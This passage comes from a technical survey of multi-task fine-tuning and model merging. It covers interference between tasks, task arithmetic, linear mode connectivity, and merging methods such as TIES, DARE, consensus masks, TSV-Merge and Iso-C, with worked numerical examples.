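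In *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-weight model on maths, science, logic and code. The weight changes from RL were almost orthogonal across tasks, with cosines around 10⁻⁵, while those from SFT overlapped heavily. They attribute this to GRPO's relative scores, which add up to zero for each question and so cancel any part of the gradient that all the answers share. SFT has no such cancellation. These results call for caution because orthogonal changes can still interfere, as in the earlier three-feature example. In Ding and colleagues' specialists, the most-changed neurons overlapped little between domains, but the most active neurons for maths and question answering overlapped much more, so a change made for one could still affect the other.

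Zhu and colleagues also found that RL worked better when they trained on the tasks one after another than when they mixed them. Compared with the starting model, scores rose by an average of 24.9% with sequential RL and 12.6% with mixed RL. With SFT, mixing worked better, raising scores by 7.4%, while sequential training lowered them by 23.1%. They suggest that differences in gradient size may have held back mixed RL.

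Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2025), in *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*, measured these differences while sampling each task equally often. On Qwen2.5-7B, the squared length of the gradient for code was up to 15 times that for a set of harder maths problems, yet code was among the tasks that improved least. In a mix of three maths tasks, the squared length for simple arithmetic was up to 33 times that for the others (5.7 times before squaring). Arithmetic improved mostly early in training, but its gradients remained the largest.

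When Wu and colleagues trained more on the tasks with large gradients, average accuracy fell in five of six comparisons. This suggests that large gradients don't show where the model has most to learn. They also did not find that answer length, reward or task difficulty explained the differences in gradient size.

### When the network is too small

Like replay, a well-balanced mix of tasks can't add capacity. In *Causes and Cures for Interference in Multilingual Translation*, Shaham, Elbayad and colleagues (2022) compared multilingual translation networks with networks of the same size trained on a single language pair. They used 15.2 million English–Spanish examples, which made up a fifth of the multilingual data. Multilingual training severely hurt translation into Spanish in networks with 11 and 44 million weights. The interference was gone at 176 million weights, and at about 700 million,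 training on the other languages considerably improved translation into Spanish.

Whether a network counts as small depends on the amount of training data. The 176-million-weight network trained on all the Spanish examples behaved much like the 44-million-weight network trained on a quarter of them, with the data for the other languages reduced in proportion.

Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, estimated how much larger a language model must be to cover more languages. They fitted the loss on one of K languages as

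L = L∞ + A·K^φ/N^α + B·K^ψ/D^β,

where N is the number of weights, D is the amount of training data per language, and L∞ is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and data. The fit gave φ = 0.11, so each added language takes up some capacity, and ψ = −0.04, so each language needs slightly less data of its own because it learns from the others. Covering four times as many languages without loss takes a model 1.4 times as large and 2.74 times as much data in total, or about a third less per language.

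A larger model doesn't remove all interference. In *A Helps B While B Hurts A*, Siboni and Rostami (2026) generated eight types of exercise from 110 papers on motor control. They fine-tuned models on different mixtures of 6,000 examples and tested them on a type left out of training. Replacing an average type with critiques of research methods lowered accuracy on multi-hop questions, which require combining several facts, by 9–12 percentage points. This happened at every size of Qwen3 they tried, from 0.6 to 32 billion weights, so a lack of capacity is an unlikely explanation. However, they scored answers by comparing their wording with a reference answer, so the critiques may partly have taught the models a style that scored badly.

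### When tasks help each other

Positive transfer occurs when training on one task improves another, often because both can use the same features. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) reports positive transfer in a 4-billion-weight Qwen3 model trained with RL on maths, coding, science, instruction following and tool use. Training on any one of the three reasoning domains (maths, coding and science) improved the other two. The jointly trained model scored 81.2 on a maths competition, compared with 77.7 for the maths specialist. It also beat the specialists at instruction following and tool use, but was slightly worse than the coding specialist at coding.

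Joint training worked much better here than it did for Cai and colleagues, probably because the domains had more in common. All five had rewards that a program could check, and the model had already gone through SFT on 14 million examples from similar domains. Cai and colleagues mixed maths with chat, which tend to have opposing effects on a model. RL on maths made its outputs less varied, while RL on chat made them more varied.

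One task can help another even if the second hurts the first. Siboni and Rostami found that training Qwen3-32B on definitions raised its accuracy on multi-hop questions by 5.3 points relative to training on an average type of exercise. But adding multi-hop questions to a mixture lowered accuracy on definitions by 1.9 points. Longpre and colleagues likewise found almost no correlation between how much one language helps another and how much the other helps it, although related languages with the same script tended to help each other more equally.

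### What the data mix can fix

The simplest way to limit how much one task dominates the others is to change how often each task is sampled during training. A common rule makes the probability of sampling a task proportional to D^(1/T), where D is its number of examples and T is a temperature. Shaham and colleagues had 40.9 million French examples and 0.61 million Romanian ones. With only these two languages, Romanian would make up 1.5% of the samples at T = 1 and 30% at T = 5. Earlier work mostly used T = 5, but Shaham and colleagues found that 1 or 2 was often better for both common and rare languages once the network was large enough.

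Leaving out a harmful task can help even more. Qwen3-32B answered 20% of Siboni and Rostami's multi-hop questions correctly before fine-tuning, and only 22% after training on an equal mix of the seven other question types. Dropping the most harmful type and two others raised this to 34%.

That only works if nobody needs the harmful task. When the model has to do both tasks, changing the proportions mostly makes it better at one and worse at the other. Cai and colleagues raised the share of maths prompts to 90%, and the model still did worse at maths than one trained on maths alone.

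### When joint training isn't an option

Joint training requires all the data at once, which isn't always possible. Two hospitals may each be able to train on their own patients' records but not share them. Within a company, teams may finish their data months apart, so a joint run has to wait for the last team.

Compute savings alone are a weaker reason to train tasks separately. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 were trained on mixed domains during RL, while GLM-4.5 and MiMo-V2-Flash were built by combining separately trained specialists. In *To Mix or To Merge*, mixed RL took 58.3% of the GPU time needed to train five specialists and distil them into one model, and gave similar results.

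The tasks may also need different training methods. One may have only written answers to imitate, which suits SFT, while another has a program that can check answers, which suits RL. Even when every task uses RL, the best settings can differ. *Block-R1* (2026) describes this problem in diffusion language models, which generate a block of text in parallel instead of one token at a time. If the model gets its highest reward on maths with one block size and on code with another, training both with a fixed block size compromises at least one of them, while separate training runs can use the best size for each.

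## Why can separately trained models be combined by adding their weights?

Adding or averaging the weights of separately trained networks, position by position, works much better if the networks started from the same pretrained base model. A weight's effect depends on the other weights in its network, so averaging two networks that started from different random weights usually ruins what both had learned.

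### Hidden units in a different order

Suppose a tiny network has one input, x, and two hidden units. Each unit multiplies x by its weight and outputs the result if it is positive, or 0 otherwise. The network adds the two outputs. With weights 1 and −1, the first unit outputs x when x is positive, the second outputs −x when x is negative, and the network computes the absolute value of x. A second network with weights −1 and 1 computes the same function with the units swapped. Averaging the two networks' weights gives 0 and 0, so the merged network outputs 0 for every input.

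Reordering the hidden units in a layer, along with the weights leading into and out of them, does not change what a network computes. As Song and Zheng explain, a network with L hidden layers of n units each therefore has (n!)ᴸ equivalent arrangements. One layer of ten units has about 3.6 million. Training from a random start settles on one arrangement more or less by chance, so unit 7 might respond to edges in one network and to patches of green in another.

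One remedy is to reorder one network's units to match the other's before averaging. Matching methods pair units that have similar weights or respond similarly to the same inputs. Crisostomi extends this from two networks to larger collections by mapping every network into one common ordering. Even then, the averaged network's internal activations can have the wrong statistics, and some methods correct this by rescaling the activations.

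Matching units between models is mostly unnecessary when they were fine-tuned from the same base model. Pretraining has already given each unit a role, and fine-tuning usually doesn't change the weights enough to alter that role.

### Linear mode connectivity

A simple way to check whether two networks are compatible is to test the networks that lie between them. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be their weights. The points on the straight line between them are

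θ(α) = (1 − α)θ₁ + αθ₂, with α from 0 to 1.

The error barrier is the highest error on this line minus the average error of its two endpoints. If the barrier is about zero, the networks have linear mode connectivity. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, measured the error at 30 evenly spaced values of α and treated a barrier below 2% as zero.

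One experiment trained two copies of each image classifier from the same random starting weights, on the same data but in different random orders. At weights between those of the two trained copies, the error rose to the level of random guessing for every classifier except a small network for handwritten digits. So sharing a starting point isn't enough for combining models this way, probably because the units began in the same order but had no settled roles yet.

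Frankle and colleagues then trained one network for a while before copying it. Copies of a small network, ResNet-20, stayed connected when they were made after 3% of training. Two larger networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photos, needed 16% and 20%. The copies also had less training left to drift apart, but giving them a full-length training run after the split made no difference in the two networks where the team checked this. Specialists split off from a base model much later, after all of its pretraining.

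The distance between the specialists matters too. Suppose specialist A is at the minimum of A's loss, and the curvature of that loss is never more than h in any direction. A standard bound, which Song and Zheng give for two models with the same loss, then also applies to A's loss alone:

L_A(average) − L_A(θ_A) ≤ (h/8)‖θ_A − θ_B‖².

In the original two-weight example, h is 10 and the squared distance between the specialists is 2, so the bound is 2.5. The actual loss was 1.375. Fine-tuning from a shared base keeps the distance between specialists small.

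However, connectivity doesn't guarantee that a merge of models trained on different tasks will perform well. In the version of the example where every curvature is 10, the loss averaged over both tasks is 5 at each specialist and lower everywhere between them, so there is no barrier. But the midpoint has a loss of 2.5 on each task, compared with 0 for that task's specialist.

### Averaging runs on the same task

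Model soups, which Wortsman and colleagues introduced in 2022, average the weights from several fine-tuning runs on the same task, for instance with different learning rates. A uniform soup includes every run. A greedy soup adds a run only if it improves the validation score. Song and Zheng report that greedy soups consistently beat both uniform soups and the individual models on ImageNet and on altered versions of it.

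Averaging the runs in a model soup is easier than merging specialists, because every run can already do the task and the average only has to preserve that shared skill. A model merged from specialists that learned different tasks has to preserve skills that only one of them has.

### Task arithmetic

*Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022) merged models that learned different tasks by adding their scaled task vectors to the base model, θ = θ₀ + λ Σᵢ τᵢ. It used a single merge coefficient, λ, for all tasks, trying values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05 and keeping the one that did best on validation data.

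Ilharco and colleagues used CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, for their image experiments. CLIP classifies an image by comparing it with a written description of each class, so it can be fine-tuned for a new task without adding an output layer. They fine-tuned a separate copy for 2,000 steps on each of eight tasks: recognising cars, textures, scenes, traffic signs, handwritten digits and house numbers, and classifying two sets of satellite images.

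Merging two specialists kept 98.9% of their accuracy on average. The best merge of all eight kept 91.2%, while a single model trained jointly on the same tasks reached 99.4% of the specialists' accuracy. One network could therefore do all eight tasks almost as well as the specialists, so most of the loss came from merging. On average, adding more task vectors improved accuracy across all eight tasks, but the merged model fell further behind the specialists on the tasks it had been given.

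Values of λ between 0.3 and 0.5 were often close to the best. The two-weight example helps to explain why the full sum is too much. Extend it to n tasks and n weights, where each task has curvature 10 in its own weight and 1 in all the others. The merge then has a loss on each task of

½[10(1 − λ)² + (n − 1)λ²].

The first term falls as λ grows because the model gets more of the change that the task needs. The second rises because the model also gets more of the changes made for other tasks. The loss on each task is lowest at λ = 10/(9 + n), which is 0.91 for two tasks and 0.59 for eight. That minimum loss rises from 0.45 with two tasks to 2.06 with eight. Joint training does no better than merging in this example, but it does with CLIP, so real merges must also lose accuracy in ways that the example leaves out.

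For text, Ilharco and colleagues downloaded six models that other people had fine-tuned from the language model T5-Base for tasks including judging film reviews, answering questions and summarising news. Merged pairs kept 96.7% of the fine-tuned models' performance on average. The results varied more than for images, and some pairs did better than the fine-tuned models.

Subtracting a task vector can make a model worse at one task while mostly preserving its performance on others. On the largest CLIP model, it lowered average accuracy on the targeted task from 64.8% to 19.0%, while accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 75.5% to 72.9%. Subtracting a vector learned from toxic comments reduced the share of toxic outputs from the language model GPT-2 Large from 4.8% to 0.8%. Subtracting a random vector of the same size had little effect in either case.

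Ilharco and colleagues also combined vectors by analogy. To judge the sentiment of Yelp reviews without labelled Yelp data, they took a vector for Amazon sentiment, added one for predicting Yelp text and subtracted one for predicting Amazon text. The resulting T5-Base model scored 93.0%, compared with 92.3% for the Amazon sentiment model and 93.4% for a model trained on labelled Yelp reviews.

### When addition works perfectly

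Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, worked out what has to be true for addition to cause no interference at all. Let f(x; θ) be the network's output on input x, and let λₜ be the merge coefficient for task t. They call a model weight-disentangled if

- f(x; θ₀ + Σₛ λₛτₛ) = f(x; θ₀ + λₜτₜ) when x is an input for task t
- f(x; θ₀ + Σₛ λₛτₛ) = f(x; θ₀) when x isn't an input for any of the tasks.

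In other words, each task vector changes the model's outputs only on its own task's inputs. If this holds with every λₜ equal to 1, the merged model behaves exactly like the model fine-tuned on each task when given that task's inputs, and like the base model on all other inputs. The definition assumes that no two tasks share inputs, which is reasonable for handwritten digits and satellite photos but less so for a language model, where one prompt may require several skills.

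Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues measured how far a pair of tasks is from this ideal by counting how often adding the second task vector changed the model's prediction on the first task's inputs, and vice versa. In a small CLIP model, this disentanglement error was low near the base model and rose once the coefficients exceeded 1. Low error doesn't imply high accuracy, since merging can also leave an inaccurate specialist's predictions unchanged.

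Disentanglement seems to depend on pretraining. When Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues fine-tuned copies of a randomly initialised network of the same design, the copies averaged 48.5% on their own tasks, but the merged model scored 5.5%, close to the 5.3% the network had scored before any training. The copies shared an architecture and starting weights, so sharing these was not enough to make merging work. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025), a thesis, lists how disentanglement arises during pretraining as an open question.

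### Fine-tuning in a linear approximation

Researchers had suspected that task arithmetic works because fine-tuning changes the weights so little that the outputs respond almost linearly. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tested this by replacing the network with its linear approximation at the base model:

f_lin(x; θ₀ + τ) = f(x; θ₀) + τᵀ∇f(x; θ₀).

Putting ordinary task vectors into this formula lowered the merged accuracy of the smallest CLIP model from 71.4% to 57.1%, so ordinary task arithmetic must rely partly on nonlinear effects. The linear version's specialists were much weaker, but merging preserved more of their performance, with retention rising from 76.5% to 81.9%.

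Linearity helps because it stops task vectors from interacting. Suppose an output is the product w₁w₂, both weights start at 0, and each of two task vectors raises one of them to 1. Neither vector changes the output on its own, but together they raise it from 0 to 1. In a model that is linear in its weights, adding both vectors always changes the output by the sum of their separate effects.

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the linear approximation itself, which made the specialists much stronger. They then added the task vectors from all eight image tasks. The table gives average accuracy, with retention in brackets:

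| CLIP model | Base model | Merge after ordinary fine-tuning | Merge after linearised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 (smallest) | 48.4% | 71.4% (76.5%) | 76.5% (85.4%) |
| ViT-B/16 | 55.2% | 75.5% (80.0%) | 81.3% (86.0%) |
| ViT-L/14 (largest) | 64.4% | 85.1% (88.8%) | 88.5% (93.5%) |

The linearised specialists were usually slightly less accurate than ordinary ones, though the gap was smaller in larger models. Dividing each merged accuracy by its retention suggests a gap of roughly 0–4 percentage points, but this is approximate because retention is an average of per-task ratios. Linearised models also take two to three times as much computation to run, which offsets some of the computation that merging saves.

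Linearity alone doesn't produce disentanglement, as Iurada, Ciccone and Tommasi (2025) point out in *Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-Tuning*. The effects of the task vectors add up neatly, but B's vector can still have an effect on A's inputs. To rule that out, each task vector must also satisfy

τₜᵀ∇f(x; θ₀) = 0 for every input x of every other task.

Pretraining may bring CLIP close to this for some pairs of tasks. Training a linearised model on one image changes its output on another only to the extent that the model's gradients on the two images overlap. When Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues trained such a model on satellite images, the components it used to represent the task were much stronger on those images than on photos of cars.

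The benefits are less consistent for text. When Iurada and colleagues repeated the comparison on three T5 models, linearised fine-tuning slightly improved retention on the medium-sized model but lowered it on the other two. On the largest, retention was 79.0%, compared with 85.3% after ordinary fine-tuning.

Enforcing the extra condition directly would require data from every other task. Iurada and colleagues instead trained only the weights that had the least effect on the base model's outputs and froze 90–99% of the network. These weights were largely the same across tasks. When they used one task's data to find and remove the least sensitive 10% of weights, the base model did about as well as before on the other tasks too. Their method raised retention to 90.7% on the smallest CLIP model and 90.6% on the largest T5, and each training step took less than half as long as in ordinary fine-tuning.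 Like linearisation, it has to be applied during fine-tuning, so it can't help someone who downloads models that are already fine-tuned.

### Small and nearly orthogonal updates

When Ilharco and colleagues compared the task vectors from models fine-tuned on different image tasks, most pairs had a cosine similarity close to zero. The largest exceptions were between related tasks, such as the two satellite datasets and the three digit-reading tasks. They suggested that this near-orthogonality lets task vectors be added with little interference.

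Small updates help merging for the same reason that they limit forgetting. Near the optimum for task A, halving task B's vector cuts the harm to A to about a quarter. Consistent with this, Ilharco and colleagues found that raising the learning rate hurt merged models more than it hurt the specialists. They also found that merged accuracy stopped improving after a few hundred steps of fine-tuning, so the specialists may not need a full training run.

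Larger models may merge better partly because each weight has to change less. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues found that larger CLIP models had lower disentanglement error over a wider range of coefficients. In *Multi-task Code LLMs* (2026), fine-tuning on code summarisation changed the weights very little, particularly in models with 7 billion weights.

Orthogonality doesn't guarantee a good merge, though. B's vector can be orthogonal to A's and still change the outputs on A's inputs, as in the earlier example with three features. Cao and colleagues found that measures of conflict between weights were barely related to whether a merge collapsed.

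*Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* (2026) suggests why orthogonality and good merges often occur together. It gives a condition that is sufficient for disentanglement and also leads to orthogonal weight vectors, so this condition could produce both. Encouraging orthogonality during fine-tuning improved several task-arithmetic methods. Other methods try to reduce interference after fine-tuning by editing the task vectors before adding them.

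### What the models must have in common

Adding weights position by position requires models with the same architecture, with the same number of layers and layer sizes. If the specialists have different output layers, for instance because they choose between different numbers of classes, the layers they share can still be merged while the output layers stay separate.

Language models also need compatible tokenizers. A tokenizer splits text into pieces and gives each piece a number, and the model's first layer stores a row of weights for each number. If row 500 stands for "cat" in one model and for a bracket in another, averaging the rows mixes two unrelated meanings. Hidden units have a similar problem, but here the vocabularies show which rows correspond, at least for the pieces that both contain. For such pairs of models, *codegen mono multi*, an experimental collection of merged models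 on the sharing platform Hugging Face, converts one vocabulary to the other before merging.

The models in that collection, which have fewer than a billion weights each, also lack a shared base because their developers pretrained them from scratch. Across 2,320 merges, the merged model's loss averaged about 1.4 nats (the natural-log unit of the loss) higher than that of the better of its two parents. These figures are provisional because the developers are redoing some of the merges, but they fit the earlier results on networks with different random starts.

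Even specialized models that share a base can end up too far apart to merge well. Code Llama and Llama 2-Chat both descend from Llama 2, but Code Llama was trained on about 500 billion further tokens, mostly code. *Extend Model Merging from Fine-Tuned to Pre-Trained Large Language Models* (2024) describes the merging methods of its time as suitable only for fine-tuned models, and proposes another for models with further pretraining. The merge collapse that Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues saw also followed extra pretraining.

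## How do merging methods reduce interference using the weights alone?

Data-free methods try to limit interference by editing the task vectors, without running any task's inputs through the networks. They differ in the assumed source of interference: the overall size of the added change, individual weights that several specialists moved, directions that the specialists' weight matrices share, or the effect of one specialist's changes on another's inputs.

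### Scaling the whole change

The simplest option is to scale down the added change with the merge coefficient λ. Suppose a task's loss is quadratic, with the same curvature in every direction, and lowest at its specialist. Moving a fraction λ of the way from the base model to the specialist then gives 1 − (1 − λ)² of the specialist's improvement. If the base model was at the minimum of a quadratic loss for another ability, the harm to that ability grows with λ². So λ = 0.5 gives 75% of the improvement with 25% of the harm the full change would cause, and λ = 0.3 gives 51% with 9%. Values above 1 overshoot the specialist and reduce performance on both.

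A smaller λ therefore protects the other tasks and the base model's general abilities but weakens each new skill. *TIES-Merging* (2023) reports that tuning λ on validation data raised task arithmetic's score on the smallest CLIP model from 60.4% to 70.1%.

But λ shrinks useful and harmful changes alike. Most other methods are designed to tell them apart, and many still scale the result by λ.

### TIES

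Yadav, Tam and colleagues designed TIES to fix two problems with averaging. If only one specialist changed a weight much, averaging dilutes its change, and if two specialists changed it in opposite directions, their changes cancel. TIES has three steps:

1. Trim each task vector by keeping its largest entries in absolute value (20% is the usual recommendation) and setting the rest to zero.
2. Elect a sign for each weight by adding up the remaining entries and taking the sign of the total.
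3. Average only the non-zero entries with that sign, scale the result by λ and add it to the base model.

Here is an example with three specialists and four weights, keeping the two largest entries of each task vector:

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist 1 | 0.9 | −0.2 | 0.05 | 0.6 |
| Specialist 2 | −0.4 | −0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Specialist 3 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.9 |
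| Plain average | 0.4 | −0.13 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| TIES, before scaling | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.55 |

Trimming leaves (0.9, 0, 0, 0.6), (0, 0, 0.8, 0.5) and (0.7, 0, 0, −0.9). Weight 3 has only one non-zero entry, so TIES keeps specialist 2's change in full, whereas the plain average cuts it to about a third. On weight 4, the positive entries sum to 1.1, which exceeds the 0.9 of the negative entry, so TIES chooses the positive sign and averages only 0.6 and 0.5.

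That discards specialist 3's largest change, and the merged weight moves 0.55 in the opposite direction. Whether this ruins task 3 depends on how steeply the task's loss rises along that weight, which can't be determined from the size of the change. The vote goes by the total size of the changes, not the number of specialists, so one specialist with large changes can outvote several with small ones.

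He, Hu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Localize-and-Stitch* that sign election works badly when only two specialists overlap on a weight, as often happens after trimming. If the example had only specialists 1 and 3, TIES would set weight 4 to −0.9 and drop the 0.6. Across many weights, each task can lose changes that matter to it wherever the other task's changes are larger.

### Keeping fewer weights

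The data-free version of Localize-and-Stitch keeps only the largest 5% of entries in each task vector. Where several specialists kept the same weight, it averages their entries regardless of sign, and it uses no λ. If it keeps two entries per specialist, as in the example, the result is (0.8, 0, 0.8, 0.07). This differs from the TIES result only at weight 4, where all three changes are averaged and almost cancel. The merged weight preserves none of the three changes, though it doesn't reverse specialist 3's.

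The method therefore relies on overlaps being rare. If specialists kept weights at random, two that each kept 20% would have a fifth of their kept weights in common, or a twentieth if each kept 5%. Real overlaps depend on the tasks. He and colleagues found that lowering the share TIES keeps to 5% didn't improve it, so keeping fewer weights isn't enough on its own. Keeping too few also loses the skill itself, and they got the best results from the data-free version when it kept 5–10%.

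Changing fewer weights can also help a merged model retain the base model's abilities. Another version of He and colleagues' method uses labelled examples to choose 1% of the weights for each task. With eight image tasks, it changed about 7% of the network and preserved the base model's accuracy on ImageNet better than the other merges they tested.

### Dropping changes at random

Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models are Super Mario*, thin out task vectors without looking at the size of the entries. Their method, DARE (drop and rescale), sets each entry to zero with probability p and divides the remaining ones by 1 − p. An entry τ thus becomes τ/(1 − p) with probability 1 − p, and 0 otherwise. Its mean is still τ, but its variance is

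τ²/(1 − p) − τ² = τ²p/(1 − p).

At p = 0.9, the standard deviation is three times the size of the entry. A network can tolerate this because each output of a layer sums contributions from many weights, so the errors partly cancel. If n entries contribute equally to an output, the noise is 3/√n of their total, or about 5% for n = 4,096. Real contributions have mixed signs, which makes the noise larger relative to their sum. The noise is still small relative to the layer's whole output if fine-tuning changed the weights only slightly.

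The measurements fit this explanation. With 90% of the entries dropped and the rest rescaled, the internal activations of WizardMath-7B, a maths model, had a cosine similarity above 0.95 to the original ones. Without rescaling, the similarity fell to about 0.68. DARE failed on WizardCoder-Python-13B, a coding model with much larger changes. The model descends from Code Llama, but Yu and colleagues measured its changes relative to Llama 2, so they included the effects of Code Llama's long extra pretraining. Many of the changes were above 0.01, whereas most changes in the other 13B specialists were below 0.002. Dropping 10% of WizardCoder's changes lowered its score on HumanEval, a coding test, from 63.4% to zero.

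Rescaling works only because DARE picks entries at random. Keeping the two largest entries of specialist 1 and doubling them would give (1.8, 0, 0, 1.2), which overshoots the original values of 0.9 and 0.6. When Yu and colleagues dropped the smallest 70% of changes in a 7B maths model and rescaled the rest, the model scored 0.37% on grade-school problems, compared with 46.7% without rescaling.

DARE makes it rare for two specialists to keep a change to the same weight, with a 1% chance for any given weight at p = 0.9. But averaged over many random draws, the merged weights are the same as with plain addition, so DARE doesn't resolve conflicts between the specialists' changes. On the small language models BERT and RoBERTa, it improved task arithmetic by an average of 0.36% and TIES by 0.84%. Results on larger models were mixed. In a merge of three 13B specialists by task arithmetic, DARE raised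 the HumanEval score from 18.3% to 23.2% but lowered the grade-school maths score from 58.5% to 56.5%.

### Consensus masks

Wang, Dimitriadis and colleagues (2024), in *Localizing Task Information for Improved Model Merging and Compression*, decide which changes to keep after adding the task vectors. A mask marks the weights that seem relevant to one task. If τ_sum is the sum of all the task vectors, the mask for task t includes every weight where

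|τₜ| ≥ κₜ|τ_sum − τₜ|.

With κₜ = 1, this selects weights where the summed change is at least as close to the specialist's change as zero is. Consensus merging then keeps the summed change only on weights that appear in at least two masks. Wang and colleagues call a weight "selfish" if it appears in only one mask and "catastrophic" if it appears in none.

In the four-weight example, the sum is (1.2, −0.4, 0.85, 0.2). With every κₜ equal to 1, specialist 1's mask contains weights 1, 2 and 4, specialist 2's contains weights 2, 3 and 4, and specialist 3's contains only weight 1. Weight 3 appears in only one mask, so it is set to zero, and the result before scaling is (1.2, −0.4, 0, 0.2).

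TIES kept the change to weight 3 because no other specialist's change opposed it. Consensus merging drops this change, specialist 2's largest, because it helps one task and might harm the others. Without inputs from the tasks, neither rule can be used to test whether the change does harm. When Wang and colleagues applied consensus masks to TIES merges of 20 image tasks, removing only the catastrophic weights worked better than also removing the selfish ones.

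### Interference without shared weights

Wang and colleagues also tested how much it matters that specialists change the same weights. They randomly divided an image model's weights into eight equal groups and fine-tuned a different group for each of eight specialists, so no two changed the same weight. Task arithmetic still kept only 76.6% of the specialists' accuracy, compared with 77.0% after ordinary fine-tuning.

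The merge did not erase anything, since undoing the changes outside a specialist's group would restore that specialist exactly. But as in the earlier three-feature example, one specialist's changes can interfere with another task by altering the outputs on that task's inputs, even when the two specialists changed no weights in common.

The experiment assigned weights at random, so a more careful selection could still help. But avoiding collisions between individual weights isn't enough. Several newer methods account for the combined effect of the changes to a whole layer.

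### Layers as matrices

Most of a network's weights belong to matrices, each of which turns a layer's input into an output. Let Δ be the part of a task vector that belongs to one of these matrices. The singular value decomposition (SVD) writes it as a sum of simple components:

Δ = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each component measures how much of the input lies along a direction v, multiplies that amount by a strength σ, called a singular value, and adds the result to the output along a direction u. The input directions are perpendicular to one another, and so are the output directions. The SVD lists the components from strongest to weakest.

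Gargiulo, Crisostomi and colleagues (2024), in *Task Singular Vectors*, use this to describe interference. A few components capture most of what a specialist learned, but different specialists' components can point in similar directions. Suppose specialists A and B each have one component of strength 1. For an input along v_A, a merge that adds them changes the output by

u_A + (v_A·v_B)u_B.

The second term is the interference, and its size is proportional to the cosine between the directions (supplement to the published version, *Task Singular Vectors*, 2025).

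The cosine between whole task vectors can miss this. For these two components, it equals (u_A·u_B)(v_A·v_B), so it is zero when their output directions are perpendicular, even if both components respond to exactly the same inputs. *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that in longer task vectors, a small overall cosine can hide a large overlap between the strongest directions.

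### Separating the directions

TSV-Merge, the merging method by Gargiulo and colleagues, tries to remove this overlap. *Exploring the potential and limitations of Model Merging for Multi-Domain Adaptation* (2026), a study of speech recognition, describes the procedure for each weight matrix:

1. Compute the SVD of each specialist's change and keep only a small share of the strongest components, such as 1/T for T specialists.
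2. Collect all the kept input directions in one matrix and all the output directions in another.
3. Replace each of the two matrices with the closest one whose columns are all perpendicular.
4. Rebuild the change from the new directions and the original strengths, scale it by λ and add it to the base model.

Keeping 1/T of each specialist's components leaves room for step 3, because a layer with 1,000 possible components can have at most 1,000 perpendicular directions. But *AdaRank* (2025) points out that cutting components isn't enough, because separate SVDs can still produce overlapping directions for different tasks. Crisostomi found that cutting and separating worked better together than either alone.

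Suppose v_A and v_B have a cosine of 0.8, which puts them 37° apart. Step 3 turns each outwards by about 27° to make them perpendicular. For an input along the original v_A, the response of B's component falls from 0.8 to 0.45, and the response of A's component falls from 1 to 0.89. Some interference remains because the method makes the components perpendicular but can't change the tasks' inputs.

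It also gives every specialist the same number of components, even if one task needs many more than another.

### Evening out the strengths

Marczak, Magistri and colleagues (2025) focus on the strengths instead in *No Task Left Behind*. They merged eight image specialists with task arithmetic and found that tasks with close relatives improved most. These were the two digit-reading tasks and traffic signs, whose specialists had changed the network in similar directions, and the two satellite tasks. Textures, cars and scenes had no close relatives and improved least.

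For example, suppose specialists 1 and 2 both need a change of strength 1 along one direction, and specialist 3 needs a change of strength 1 along another. Their sum has strengths 2 and 1. Scaling the sum by λ = 0.5 gives specialists 1 and 2 the right amount but specialist 3 only half of what it needs. With λ = 1, specialist 3 gets the right amount, but the other two get twice what they need.

Iso-C adds the specialists' matrices, computes the SVD of the sum and replaces every singular value with the average. In the example, both strengths become 1.5, and λ = ⅔ scales them to 1, exactly the strength every specialist requires. Like task arithmetic, Iso-C uses validation data to choose λ.

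Flattening gives every direction the same strength, even one that had almost none. If the sum had a third component of strength 0.01, perhaps just noise from training, Iso-C would raise it to about 1. Marczak and colleagues found that the weakest directions contributed very little to accuracy. Iso-C also can't recover a change that is missing from the sum, for instance because two specialists' changes cancelled out.

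Iso-CTS uses that space for individual tasks. It keeps the strongest directions of the sum, removes them from each specialist's matrix, and takes the strongest directions from what is left. It then makes all the directions perpendicular, as TSV-Merge does, and gives them equal strength. By default, 80% of the directions come from the sum, so with 20 tasks and 1,000 directions, 800 are shared and each task gets 10. Iso-CTS was about as accurate as Iso-C on 8 tasks, but up to 2.8 points more accurate on larger sets. All these tests used image models.

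### Why do both remedies help?

TSV-Merge treats shared directions as the source of interference and separates them. Iso-C starts from the directions that specialists share and makes them equally strong. The two methods can have the same effect, although their approaches seem opposite.

If the output directions of the earlier two components also have a cosine of 0.8, adding the components gives singular values of 1.8 and 0.2. This nearly doubles the part they share and almost removes the part that distinguishes them. TSV-Merge makes the directions perpendicular and keeps the original strengths of 1, so both singular values of the merged matrix are 1. Iso-C replaces 1.8 and 0.2 with their average, which is also 1, and in this case the two methods produce the same matrix.

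TSV-Merge and Iso-C differ when the components have unequal strengths. TSV-Merge preserves these differences, which helps if they reflect what the task needs but also lets specialists with large updates dominate. Iso-C gives all components equal strength, which protects specialists with small updates but discards any useful information about how large a change should be.

Marczak and colleagues attribute the benefit to how well the merged matrix covers the specialists' directions. They take the smallest number of directions that reproduces the merged matrix to within 5% and measure how much of each specialist's matrix lies within them. Across the eight tasks, this alignment correlated at 0.88 with how much of the specialist's gain the merge kept, while cosine similarity had no clear relationship with the gain kept. When they gradually evened out the directions' strengths, alignment and accuracy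 rose together.

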